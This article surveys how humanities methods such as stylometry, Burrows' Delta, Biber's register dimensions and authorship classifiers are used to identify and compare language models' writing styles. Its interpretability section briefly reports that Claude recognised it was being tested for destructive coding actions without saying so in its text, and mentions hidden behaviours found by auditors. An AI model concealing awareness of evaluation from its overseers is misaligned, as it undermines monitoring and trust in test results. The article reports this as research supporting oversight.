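# Stylometry, textual criticism and other humanities methods for analysing language model outputs

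## What the methods are and what they are asked to find

Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style, usually by counting common words and other small features. It is one of four families of humanities methods that researchers now apply to text from language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants. Textual and genetic criticism reconstruct, respectively, how scribes copied a work and how its author composed it. Close reading and semiotics examine how a text creates meaning. Forensic authorship analysis tests claims about who wrote a document, often for a court. All four start from the words on the page, which is much of their appeal here, because almost anyone can collect a model's outputs but few people outside the developer can examine a commercial model's inner workings.

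### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A program called a tokenizer divides the text into tokens, not always where a reader would. Perlow's *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses*, a 2024 essay in the literary journal PMLA, gives "dv" and "ug" as examples of the odd strings that can be tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the process with the longer text.

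The operator can use a setting called temperature to make the most likely token more or less probable before each draw. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, the token's probability at temperature $T$ is $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$. At $T = 1$, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares both numbers before rescaling them, which raises the more likely token to about 69%. Low temperatures therefore make a model's outputs more alike and easier to recognise. Alsadhan (2026) kept the temperature at 1.0 in *Decoding AI Authorship*, a study of models imitating poets and politicians, to avoid inflating the results in this way.

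One prompt can yield many texts because the model's output is drawn at random. Ten places where the model could continue in either of two ways are enough for 1,024 different answers, and a page of prose has far more than ten. An editor of Lucretius has only the manuscripts that survived, but someone studying a model can generate another thousand answers the same day. A single answer is weak evidence, because a striking phrase in it may be one the model uses often or a result of chance, and the only way to tell is to generate more answers to the same prompt.

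The probabilities come from training. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next token across a vast body of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model, to reduce its errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then turn it into an assistant by training it further on example answers and by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards some answers above others. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The new model can pick up the other model's verbal habits along with its skills, so it makes sense to ask which earlier models it descends from. Developers within a single company do something similar when they use answers from one of their own models to train the next.

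### Four families of methods

Stylometry developed around the question of which candidate wrote a disputed text. Its most famous case is the *Federalist Papers*, 85 essays published under the name "Publius" in 1787 and 1788 to urge Americans to ratify the Constitution. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the series, but historians disagreed over whether twelve of the essays were Hamilton's or Madison's. *Analyzing the Federalist Papers* (2025) recounts that the historian Douglass Adair proposed an author for each essay in 1944, and that some twenty years later the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace reached the same answer by counting words. They had a computer for the calculations but no electronic text, so they cut a printed copy into single words and counted them.

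The words that helped tell the candidates apart were ordinary ones such as "upon", which Hamilton used far more often than Madison did. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, credits the study with two principles that most later work accepted. The first is to prefer frequent words, because they appear reliably and writers barely control their use. Burrows' Delta, the field's standard measure of distance between texts, also relies on frequent words. The second is to combine evidence from many words that each separate the candidates only weakly. The two statisticians used essays of known authorship to estimate how often each man used each word. They then calculated how much more probable a disputed essay's word counts were if Madison had written it than if Hamilton had, a comparison now known in forensic work as a likelihood ratio. Multiplying the results word by word assumes that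 words occur independently of one another, which they don't, so the statisticians checked how badly the assumption failed and made corrections. The study attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison.

Joseph Rudman had called the study arguably the most famous and most successful of its kind, but he later asked in *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* whether the flaws in this whole line of research invalidate its results. One of his worries was editing. Hamilton may have altered Madison's prose, and newspaper copy editors and later editors also edited the text, so some of the words counted may be neither man's.

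Textual criticism studies how the differing copies of a work descend from one another. Scribes made mistakes when copying books by hand, and later scribes reproduced those mistakes. Two manuscripts that share an unlikely error probably share an ancestor, and with enough such errors a scholar can draw a family tree, or stemma. In the textbook example, an 1850 edition of the Roman poet Lucretius, Karl Lachmann argued that the surviving manuscripts all went back to one lost copy and worked out how many lines that copy had to a page. Genetic criticism is a related method that studies a work before its publication. It uses the author's notes, drafts and corrections, called the avant-texte, to recover the order and logic of the writing. Gustave Flaubert left thousands of pages of drafts for *Madame Bovary*, and critics have used them to follow single sentences from one version to the next.

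Close readers work out what a passage means and which details of the wording support that interpretation. They use a line of a poem to form a view of the whole, and that view changes how they read the line. *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) takes this "hermeneutic circle" as its starting point for judging AI systems. In semiotics, the study of signs, critics also examine the conventions, or codes, that let a reader make sense of a text. In *S/Z* (1970), the French critic Roland Barthes cut a short story by Balzac into 561 fragments and traced five codes through them. Another critic could cut the story up differently and find other codes, which is a serious difficulty in using the method as a detector.

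Forensic analysts also try to establish who wrote a text, but with less text to work from and higher stakes. In 1950 Britain hanged Timothy Evans for murdering his infant daughter. John Christie, a neighbour in the same house, later proved to be a serial killer. In 1968 the Swedish linguist Jan Svartvik analysed the statements Evans had given to police at Notting Hill and found that the incriminating passages differed in grammar from the rest, which raised doubts about whose words they were. Cases like this often call for verification (did this person write it?), whereas the *Federalist* problem was one of attribution (which of these people wrote it?). Verification tends to be harder because anyone else could have written the text, not just a few known candidates.

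### Traits, provenance and behavioural shifts

Researchers have used these methods to look for three things in language models' writing. The first is a trait, a feature of a model's writing that recurs across prompts and is rarer in other models' writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a likely example. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was strongest with users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which placed instructions to be playful ahead of the conversation. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had, which suggests that the habit belongs to the model itself and doesn't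 come only from the instructions. However, OpenAI compared its models only with one another.

A behavioural shift is a lasting change in what a model does, after an update, further training or a silent replacement. Detecting one requires comparing the model's current outputs with its past outputs. OpenAI counted words in ChatGPT's outputs and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" 52% more common. Someone without access to old outputs could have noticed the word "goblin" without knowing that anything had changed.

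Provenance means which model wrote a text, or which models' outputs were used to train another model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify whether a passage came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. It was right on 97.1% of passages it had not seen, compared with about 20% for guessing. The signal was largely in word choice, yet it persisted after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised the text. Such a classifier can identify the source without showing which traits distinguish it. When a model has been distilled from another, a trait it inherited from that teacher may also point an investigator to the teacher.

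### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by measuring its internal activations or weights. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes between taking in words and producing them. Weights are the parameters set during training, and they determine how one list turns into the next. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the field exists because developers design the training process but do not design the mechanisms it produces, or in most cases understand them.

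One approach is to choose a concept and look for it in a model's activations, usually with a probe, a simple classifier that takes activations rather than text as input. If a probe can identify a word's part of speech from the activations alone, the network contains that information. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list syntactic categories and sentence length among the things researchers looked for in the early years. But as Sharkey and colleagues warn, probes detect correlations, and the information they find may have no influence on what the model writes.

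The other approach is to divide the network into parts first and then work out what each part does. Individual neurons seemed unsuitable as parts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary, hoping that each entry would represent one thing a person can name. Whether this second model is necessary is now disputed. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that most neurons are understandable as they are. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Their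 companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had undergone further training.

Some newer tools give their results in prose. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method in which one copy of Claude describes an activation in words and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close rebuild. Anthropic applied the method to a test of whether Claude would do something destructive, such as deleting important files, while writing code. The descriptions contained signs that the model had recognised a test 16% of the time, but Claude's own text never mentioned this, so close reading of that text would not have found it. Some descriptions wrongly include details that appear nowhere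 in the transcript, and Anthropic tries to corroborate descriptions by independent methods before trusting them fully.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, calls reading a model's outputs and written reasoning a black-box method and inspecting its activations a white-box method. People at Anthropic worry that black-box methods will catch less as models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words. All four families of humanities methods are black-box methods.

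Benchmarks are different from probes and autoencoders, which is easy to forget when humanists contrast interpretation with measurement in general. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it doesn't record how the model arrived at its answers. Kommers and colleagues object that benchmarks assume tasks with one correct solution, which writing a poem or a letter doesn't have. That is a fair complaint about scores, but it has no bearing on whether a probe or an autoencoder can detect something a critic would care about. Perlow does address the inside of the model, arguing that its parameters are too many and too tangled to interpret directly, so engineers end up doing a kind of rhetoric. This was a reasonable summary in 2024, when Perlow used ablation (cutting out part of the network to see what stops working) as an example of how blunt the tools were. Work on autoencoders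 and neurons has since weakened the argument a good deal.

### What it takes to show that interpretability misses something

A claim that text analysis has detected something interpretability misses should meet four conditions. The first is that the finding holds on new prompts. Because outputs are sampled randomly and have thousands of countable features, some pattern will distinguish any two sets of text, and most such patterns disappear in the next set. Testing on held-back passages, as Sun and colleagues did, is the minimum, and a different kind of prompt is a harder test.

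The finding also has to hold after controlling for topic and genre. Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson in 1962 that words like "war" and "executive" were useless for telling Hamilton from Madison, because they depend on the subject rather than the writer. Comparing one model's cover letters with another's short stories raises the same problem. Alsadhan gave the models topics drawn from the real poems' keywords and deleted stock openings such as "Sure, here is" before classifying the text. The topics seem less closely matched for the tweets, since the models wrote only about economics and healthcare, while the politicians' tweets came from their whole available output.

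Facts outside the text should then confirm the finding. The goblin case is a good example. Employees and users noticed the goblins by reading, a word count confirmed the impression, and OpenAI then checked its training records. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. Few outside investigators will have records like that, so most may have to rely on a developer's later admission or study a model whose training history is public.

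Finally, someone must have looked for the same thing with internal methods and failed to find it. The goblin case does not meet this condition, since OpenAI's account mentions no search of the activations. A probe might or might not have detected the creatures. Such a search requires access to the weights, so independent scholars can attempt it only on models with released weights.

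## Measuring style by word frequency

Most stylometric methods follow Mosteller and Wallace in relying on frequent words, chiefly function words (articles, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions). *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) points out that writers find it hard to control these words consistently. Someone parodying Hemingway will remember to use short sentences but probably won't think about how often he wrote "of".

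Common words can also be measured more reliably. If "the" makes up 6% of a writer's prose, a 1,000-word sample should contain about 60 of them, and chance will typically shift that count by seven or eight either way. A word that the writer uses once in 5,000 words will probably not appear in the sample, so its absence is not useful evidence.

Stylometrists argued that common words are good evidence of style because writers have little conscious control over how they use them. That argument was developed for human writers, and it doesn't obviously apply to a language model, which picks "of" by the same procedure as any other word. Word frequencies can still be calculated for a model's output, but researchers have had to test whether common words separate machine prose from human prose.

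### Burrows' Delta

The Australian literary scholar John Burrows published Delta in 2002. It reduces the difference between two texts to a single number. The analyst lists the most frequent words in the whole collection, often the top 100 or the top 1,000, and works out what percentage of each text each word accounts for. Those percentages are not yet comparable, because a gap of half a percentage point is modest for "the" and enormous for "upon". The analyst therefore converts each percentage to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the text lies above or below the collection's average for that word:

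$$z_i(A) = \frac{f_i(A) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $f_i(A)$ is the frequency of word $i$ in text $A$, $\mu_i$ is the word's average frequency across the collection, and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation, a measure of how much the texts usually differ. Delta is the average gap between the two texts' z-scores over the $n$ chosen words, ignoring plus and minus signs:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| z_i(A) - z_i(B) \right|$$

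The figures in this example are invented, and a real analysis would use far more than three words. The z-scores are in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0% | 0.5 | 6.5% (+1.0) | 5.5% (−1.0) | 6.25% (+0.5) |
| of | 3.0% | 0.4 | 3.4% (+1.0) | 3.2% (+0.5) | 3.4% (+1.0) |
| and | 2.8% | 0.4 | 2.4% (−1.0) | 2.6% (−0.5) | 2.5% (−0.75) |

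The gaps between A and B are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.5, so Delta is 1.0. The gaps between A and C are 0.5, 0 and 0.25, so Delta is 0.25. If A were a disputed text and B and C were by the two candidate authors, the lower Delta would suggest that the author of C is more likely to have written A.

*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) uses the measure to compare the novel with each candidate author and chooses the nearest. Some candidate is always nearest, even when the real author isn't on the list. The analysis leaves out pronouns and words that appear in too few of the texts, because their frequency can depend on the story, as that of "I" does in a first-person novel.

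*Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) cites a 2009 survey by Koppel, Schler and Argamon, who regarded authorship attribution as broadly solved when there is a fixed list of candidates and plenty of text. They thought word counts alone were insufficient when the list is open, the known and disputed texts differ in genre, or the texts are very short. Researchers who study language models encounter all three conditions.

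### Cosine Delta and clustering

Cosine Delta is a popular variant. It treats a text's z-scores as an arrow in a space with one axis for each word, and it measures the angle between two arrows:

$$\Delta_{\cos}(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_i z_i(A)\,z_i(B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i z_i(B)^2}}$$

Cosine Delta depends only on the direction of the arrows. In the invented example, the cosine distance is 1 between A and B and about 0.04 between A and C. Suppose a text D has z-scores of +0.5, +0.5 and −0.5, each half of A's. By Burrows' original Delta, D is 0.5 from A, twice as far as C is, but the cosine distance between A and D is zero.

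In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution* (2017), Evert, Proisl and colleagues ran controlled experiments to find out why this variant had improved results. The improvement came mainly from scaling every arrow to the same length. They concluded that the pattern of deviations across the common words reveals more about the author than the size of the deviations or a few special words. For example, an author who overuses "the" and underuses "and" may do so strongly in one book and mildly in the next.

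Analysts often sort a whole collection by calculating the distance between every pair of texts and looking for groups. Hierarchical clustering starts with each text as its own group and repeatedly joins the two nearest groups until only one is left. In the example, A and C join first, at 0.25. B is 1.0 from A and 0.75 from C, so it joins them at the average, 0.875. The output is a tree diagram called a dendrogram. The program doesn't use authorship labels, so if human and machine texts end up on separate branches, the difference between them must be among the largest in the collection. However, the program will draw a tree for any set of texts, and the analyst decides which branches count as groups.

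Unlike clustering, a trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can use any feature that predicts the label. This makes it more sensitive than clustering, but also more likely to succeed because of features that have little to do with style.

### Biber's dimensions

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber studied how registers differ. A register is the kind of language that suits a situation, such as a news report or a phone call. He counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in texts from 23 registers and looked for features that rise and fall together. For instance, texts with many past-tense verbs tend to have many third-person pronouns, because both are common in stories. Using factor analysis, a technique for summarising many correlated measurements with a few underlying ones, he found six dimensions, including one from narrative to non-narrative and another from involved, personal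 language to dense information. A text's score on each dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts. Learning that a text is unusually informational is more useful than learning that it has a Delta of 0.9 from another text.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used these dimensions to compare 16 models with human writers. They gave each model the first 500 words of an English text, had it write a continuation, and compared the result with what the human author had written next. Most models' continuations were more informational than the human ones. They also used more explicit reference, often much more, spelling out what people leave to words like "here" and "now". The models differed much less from the human writers in narrative style.

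Human texts also change between their first and second parts, so the researchers used that change as their unit of measurement. By this measure, the base version of Llama 3.1, which had been pre-trained but not trained as an assistant, drifted about as little as the human authors did. An older base model, davinci-002, also did well. Much of what makes these texts read as machine-written may therefore come from assistant training. In Czech, which the researchers measured on a separate set of eight dimensions, no model came close to the human baseline, and the best score was about as bad as the worst ones in English.

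Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object that a model given a long stretch of human text only has to continue the patterns in it. They instead gave seven open models descriptions of a situation, such as a conversation's topic and participants, and compared the output with human texts from five registers. They measured the distance between whole distributions of Biber's features, since two sets of texts can have the same averages but differ in variety. They also measured the distance between pairs of human samples to estimate chance variation, and every model was further from the human texts than that. Which model came closest depended on the register, and larger models had no consistent advantage. All seven models had been through assistant training, so the experiment doesn't contradict the good result for base models.

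### Human and machine texts compared

*Stylometric comparisons of human versus AI-generated creative writing* (O'Sullivan, 2025) applied Burrows' Delta to 380 short stories. Crowd workers wrote 250 of them, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated a total of 80, and Meta's Llama 3 70B generated 50. These models are now several generations old. Every story continued one of two openings in which a human creates an artificial human, and either the creator or somebody else falls in love with it. The stories were meant to be 150 to 500 words long. O'Sullivan calculated Delta on the 100 most frequent words and displayed the distances as a dendrogram and a two-dimensional map.

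Each model's stories formed a tight group, and the models' groups shared a broader branch of their own. The human stories were more scattered. GPT-4's stories were closer to one another than GPT-3.5's, a few of which were grouped with the human stories. O'Sullivan concludes that the models could not yet write fiction statistically indistinguishable from a human's.

Giving people and models the same openings was sensible, because otherwise the program might have grouped the stories by plot. But O'Sullivan reports no accuracy figure, so readers have to judge the separation from the pictures and can't tell how many stories were placed in the wrong group. O'Sullivan describes the results as preliminary and warns against using stylometry to police students' work.

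In *Stylometric Approach to AI-generated Texts*, Pawłowski and Walkowiak (2026) used word frequencies to distinguish human from machine prose. They took 744 samples from twentieth-century French prose by 22 authors. Five models summarised each sample in 500 words, then wrote a new story from the summary in the style of the original author. This produced 3,255 machine texts with the same plots as the human ones. They classified each text by its five nearest neighbours, using a weighted count of frequent words instead of Delta. With the 100 most frequent words, they correctly labelled 96.9% of texts as human or machine.

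About 81% of the collection was machine-written, so that figure should be compared with the 81% a program would score by always answering "machine". With only the five most frequent words, the method scored 82.7%, barely above that baseline. Accuracy reached 91% with ten words, peaked with 100 words, and then fell slowly to 89% with 5,000. Stylometrists who prefer common words would have predicted roughly this pattern.

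Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, trained models to imitate authors, whereas the French models were only prompted to do so. They began with three sets of real Russian diaries: one by the writer Mikhail Prishvin, one by twenty randomly chosen authors, and one of work diaries by more than a hundred people. Four chatbots wrote entries in Prishvin's style after seeing two real ones. Four more sets came from versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model, trained on the diaries. The researchers cut each of the eleven sets to 6,000 tokens and clustered the sets.

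They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when a grouping matches the true labels no better than chance and 1 when it matches them perfectly.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Cosine Delta on trigrams (runs of three words) | 0.70 |
| Burrows' original Delta on single words | 0.53 |
| Trained neural classifier | 0.28 |
| Cosine Delta on single words | 0.12 |

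With only eleven sets to place, moving one can change the score a good deal, and the researchers chose the winning combination after trying several on the same diaries. But they then tried trigrams on data from a Russian detection contest with thirteen other models, and human and machine text separated again. Oddly, cosine Delta did poorly on single words, though it had done well at telling human authors apart. A version of Delta that works on novels may not work on chatbots.

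Burrows' original Delta could not distinguish one trained model's imitation of Prishvin from the real Prishvin, even though the imitation's entries were partly nonsense. A human parodist would be more likely to get the sense right and the small words wrong. The trigram version of Delta grouped the imitation with the other machine texts. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya think that trigrams capture how a writer links clauses, through connecting phrases such as the Russian for "about the fact that", and that this is harder for models to reproduce.

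Trained classifiers can work with much less text. Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples*, asked six models to describe about 2,400 topics from Wikipedia in ten sentences each. Their classifier, a large set of small decision trees, used the frequencies of words, parts of speech and short sequences of both. They tested it only on topics left out of its training data. It distinguished Wikipedia from GPT-4 with 98% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, and did at least as well with the other five models. When they left one model out of training and tested the classifier on that model's texts, it still flagged 88% of GPT-4's texts and at least 94% of every other model's. Paraphrasing the texts with software made little difference, and the classifier detected more than 98% of the rewritten versions. This is strong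 evidence that machine-written encyclopaedic prose is recognisable, at least for models of that generation.

*Interpretable Text Classification Applied to the Detection of LLM-generated Creative Writing* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) used even shorter samples. The researchers cut twelve detective novels by Agatha Christie and Dorothy L. Sayers into 8,068 excerpts of about 100 words and had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one. Five standard classifiers, given only single words and punctuation marks, were between 93% and 98% accurate on excerpts held back for testing. Human readers did no better than chance. The best classifier added up a weight for each word, so the researchers could see which words had determined each result.

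### What else could separate the texts

The experiments above show that texts from certain models differ from certain human texts. That isn't enough to show that a model has a style of its own, because the difference could have other causes.

Suvanto and colleagues' list of deciding words shows some of these reasons. Christie and Sayers were British and wrote these books in the 1920s and 1930s. They spelled "to-day" with a hyphen and used some French, and GPT-4.1 modernised the spelling and removed most of the French. The word "exited" never occurs in the human excerpts but appears 61 times in the rewritten ones used for training. A living American novelist would share many of these habits with GPT-4.1, and the classifier might well mistake that novelist for a machine. Testing on held-back excerpts can't reveal this problem because those excerpts came from the same twelve books.

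Function words don't seem to have been the main factor here either. When the researchers removed 100 frequent words to which the classifier gave substantial weight, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 88%. Removing the 100 most frequent words overall, including "the" and "a", lowered accuracy less, although these are the words Delta would mainly use.

Genre is a problem for Przystalski and colleagues too, as they acknowledge. Wikipedia's entries contained more dates and proper names than the models' versions did, which is a difference in content as much as in style. The researchers also tried their method on a public test that used tweets, how-to articles and legal documents for training, and reviews and news for testing. The method had been nearly perfect on encyclopaedia entries, but here it scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the 0.66 of a simple baseline. The cause of the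 drop is hard to identify because the human and machine texts both changed genre at once.

A list of the most frequent words can still reflect the topic of the texts. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with GPT-3.5's texts on the same topics. They found eight content words among the 50 most frequent in their collection, including "life", "ethical" and "water", so they kept only the top 27 words, all of them function words. Those 27 words separated most of the human texts from the machine ones. GPT-3.5 used fewer function words overall, but it used "and" more. O'Sullivan's list of 100 words came from stories all about love and artificial humans, and O'Sullivan mentions no filtering, so the list may well include "human", "love" and a good many pronouns.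 If a model kept repeating the nouns in its instructions, that alone would make its stories look more alike on this measure.

Length matters because chance shifts word frequencies more in short texts than in long ones. A 300-word story by a writer whose true rate for "the" is 6% should contain about 18 instances, give or take four, so the measured frequency could easily be 4.6% or 7.4%. A word used once in a thousand words will be absent from about three-quarters of such stories. This noise normally blurs groups rather than creating them, so O'Sullivan's clusters are, if anything, more impressive for having appeared in such short texts. But noise also makes short texts look more varied than long ones by the same writer. O'Sullivan gives only the overall range of lengths, so if the human stories were shorter on average, some of their extra variety could be noise. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya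 avoided this problem by cutting every set to the same size. Nieth and colleagues did something similar for single texts, limiting human and machine samples to about 400 tokens, the minimum length at which they consider Biber's features stable.

The instructions given to a model can also produce clusters, as Pawłowski and Walkowiak discovered by accident when each model's texts split into two groups on their map. The gender and origin of the imitated authors didn't explain the split, and neither did the date or genre of the books. The researchers eventually found that the groups matched the two prompts they had used, the original and a second one asking for a longer version when a story was too short. If they hadn't known about the second prompt, they might have concluded that each model had two styles.

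Milička and colleagues created a similar effect on purpose. They had GPT-3.5 continue texts with either a short instruction or the long instructions that OpenAI had used for ChatGPT. On Biber's dimensions, GPT-3.5 with the long instructions resembled GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than GPT-3.5 with the short instruction. Temperature had no systematic effect on the dimensions. Matching the instructions therefore seems more important than matching the temperature when comparing two models.

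Some prompts produce the word choices that later identify a text as machine-written. Suvanto and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep the details of each excerpt but make it look structurally different. GPT-4.1 replaced "said" with "remarked" or "responded" and "door" with "entrance", and such substitutions were the largest group of telltale words. The researchers estimate that the rewritten excerpts had about 22% more varied vocabulary than the originals. They acknowledge that a model might not use synonyms this way when writing freely, but say that machine text remained highly detectable in preliminary experiments where they didn't ask for a rewrite.

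Comparing many people with a few models is a harder problem to fix. O'Sullivan reads the scattered human stories as a sign of individuality and the tightly grouped machine stories as a sign of uniformity. But the machine stories came from only three models, and a hundred stories by one crowd worker might have formed a tight group as well. The same problem affects the finding by Przystalski and colleagues that GPT-4's grammar is more standardised than Wikipedia's, which they noted was perhaps to be expected, since so many people write Wikipedia.

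Dentella and colleagues' results also make the uniformity look less certain. The researchers reduced their 27 function words to two main dimensions and measured the spread of the middle half of the texts on each. On the first dimension, the spread was 1.62 for the 50 students' essays and 1.23 for GPT-3.5's. On the second, it was 1.63 for the students and 2.07 for GPT-3.5. One model thus varied about as much as 50 students, which surprised the researchers. The topics may explain why O'Sullivan's result was different, since GPT-3.5 wrote on 50 subjects here, whereas each model in O'Sullivan's collection repeatedly answered the same two prompts.

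GPT-3.5 varied less than human writers from one register to another. When the prompts asked for 1,000 words, its essays and encyclopaedia entries were statistically indistinguishable on the first dimension, while the human essays and entries were far apart. With simpler prompts that set no length, its two registers differed, but still by less than the human ones. The wording of the prompts and the length of the texts changed together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

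The French collection allows a fairer comparison because it has many samples from each human author. Pawłowski and Walkowiak measured how far each text was from its nearest neighbour by the same author or, for machine texts, by the same model imitating the same author. Based on the 500 most frequent words, the average distance was 0.37 for the human authors and between 0.38 and 0.49 for the models, so a single novelist was at least as consistent as a model imitating that novelist. The human authors also differed more from one another than the imitations did. With the 100 most frequent words, the researchers could identify the author of 73% of the human samples, but the author being imitated in only 29% of the machine texts. The gap nearly closed at 5,000 words, probably because the list then included names and other words that the models had taken from the plot summaries. The models seem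 to have copied the novelists' subject matter much better than their use of common words.

This is good evidence that something in the models' writing persists while they imitate different people, at least in French fiction and with one set of prompts. It doesn't establish that what persists is specific to any one model. Milička and colleagues found that most models differ from human prose in the same directions, so a stylometrist could separate human from machine text very accurately using habits that all assistants share.

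## Whether each model has a style of its own

Linguists call one person's distinctive language habits an idiolect. Dentella and colleagues include word choice, set phrases, punctuation, misspellings and grammar. Milička and colleagues coined "aidiolect" for the AI equivalent. They think researchers now mostly agree that there is no single AI language, and that ChatGPT and Gemini each have their own way of writing when not asked to write like someone else. But they also describe "stylistic attractors", patterns that most models drift towards, which make it hard to tell which habits belong to which model.

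Some of a model's habits are common to AI assistants in general, such as the dense, informational prose measured on Biber's dimensions. Others may be common to the models of one laboratory, to one model family (Claude Opus, say), or only to one exact version (Claude Opus 5.5). A habit found in every OpenAI model is more like a dialect than an idiolect. Many experiments described as identifying the model identify only the laboratory that made it.

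The claim that a model has an idiolect rests on three premises: its habits recur across prompts, they differ from other models' habits, and they persist when the user asks for another genre or gives instructions about how to write. Habits that don't recur may just be reactions to a particular question. Demanding perfect consistency for the third premise would be unfair, because people adapt too. Dentella and colleagues give the example of someone who says "hey guys!" to friends and "good morning, Your Honor" in court.

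### Habits that recur across prompts and differ between models

The best-known evidence for the first two premises is a classifier that Sun and colleagues built to tell apart responses from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced all five. The researchers gave every model the same prompts, so the subject of a text couldn't reveal its source. They collected 11,000 responses from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the remaining 1,000.

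To find out whether the habits recur, they trained classifiers on responses to one collection of prompts and tested them on responses to others. They used four small open models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and four collections, two of which came from real users' conversations. Accuracy never fell below 88.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. This strongly supports the first premise, because a classifier that had learned only how each model answers one sort of question would have done much worse.

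The classifier was nearly perfect at telling apart models from different companies, but it distinguished four sizes of one Qwen model only 59.8% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Models in the same family seem to share most, though not all, of their stylistic features. Assistant training adds a good deal to the differences between companies. The classifier identified the four small assistants 96.3% of the time and their base versions, which had only been pre-trained, 87.3%. Sampling settings barely affect style. Given text that one Llama model had produced at five different temperatures, a classifier picked the right temperature 37.9% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

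Sun and colleagues then altered the texts in various ways to find out where the signal was. Guessing would give 20% in every row.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy on five chat models |
|---|---|
| Original text | 97.1% |
| Text without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same, with the words shuffled | 88.9% |
| The same, with the letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting alone, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
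| Paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| Translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

The result for shuffled words supports the stylometric approach, because word counts alone are nearly enough to tell the models apart. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" noticeably less than the other four models. Openings and transitions also helped, with ChatGPT favouring "certainly" and "overall" and Claude favouring "according to" and "based on". A much simpler classifier that used only single words and pairs of words reached 85.5%.

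The result for translations is more puzzling, since no English words remain in them. Sun and colleagues conclude that meaning reveals the source more than exact wording does. It seems safer to conclude that either the words or the content alone would be enough to identify the source.

The features that survive translation are mostly the choice, number and order of the model's points, which many stylometrists would call content rather than style. Sun and colleagues also trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, so their results show that a paraphrase still contains information about its source, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary ChatGPT text would recognise a paraphrase of it.

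All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models, which is a serious limitation outside the laboratory. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and tested the classifier on Grok's texts, it labelled 82.8% of them as ChatGPT's.

### Changes of genre and instruction

Dentella and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's essays and encyclopaedia entries, whichever prompt produced them, were closer to one another than to the human texts. GPT-3.5 used many nouns, put adjectives in front of them and joined phrases with "and", and it used few adverbs or past-tense verbs. These habits appeared in both genres, as an idiolect should. But the study included only one model, so it could not show whether they were GPT-3.5's own or common to AI assistants.

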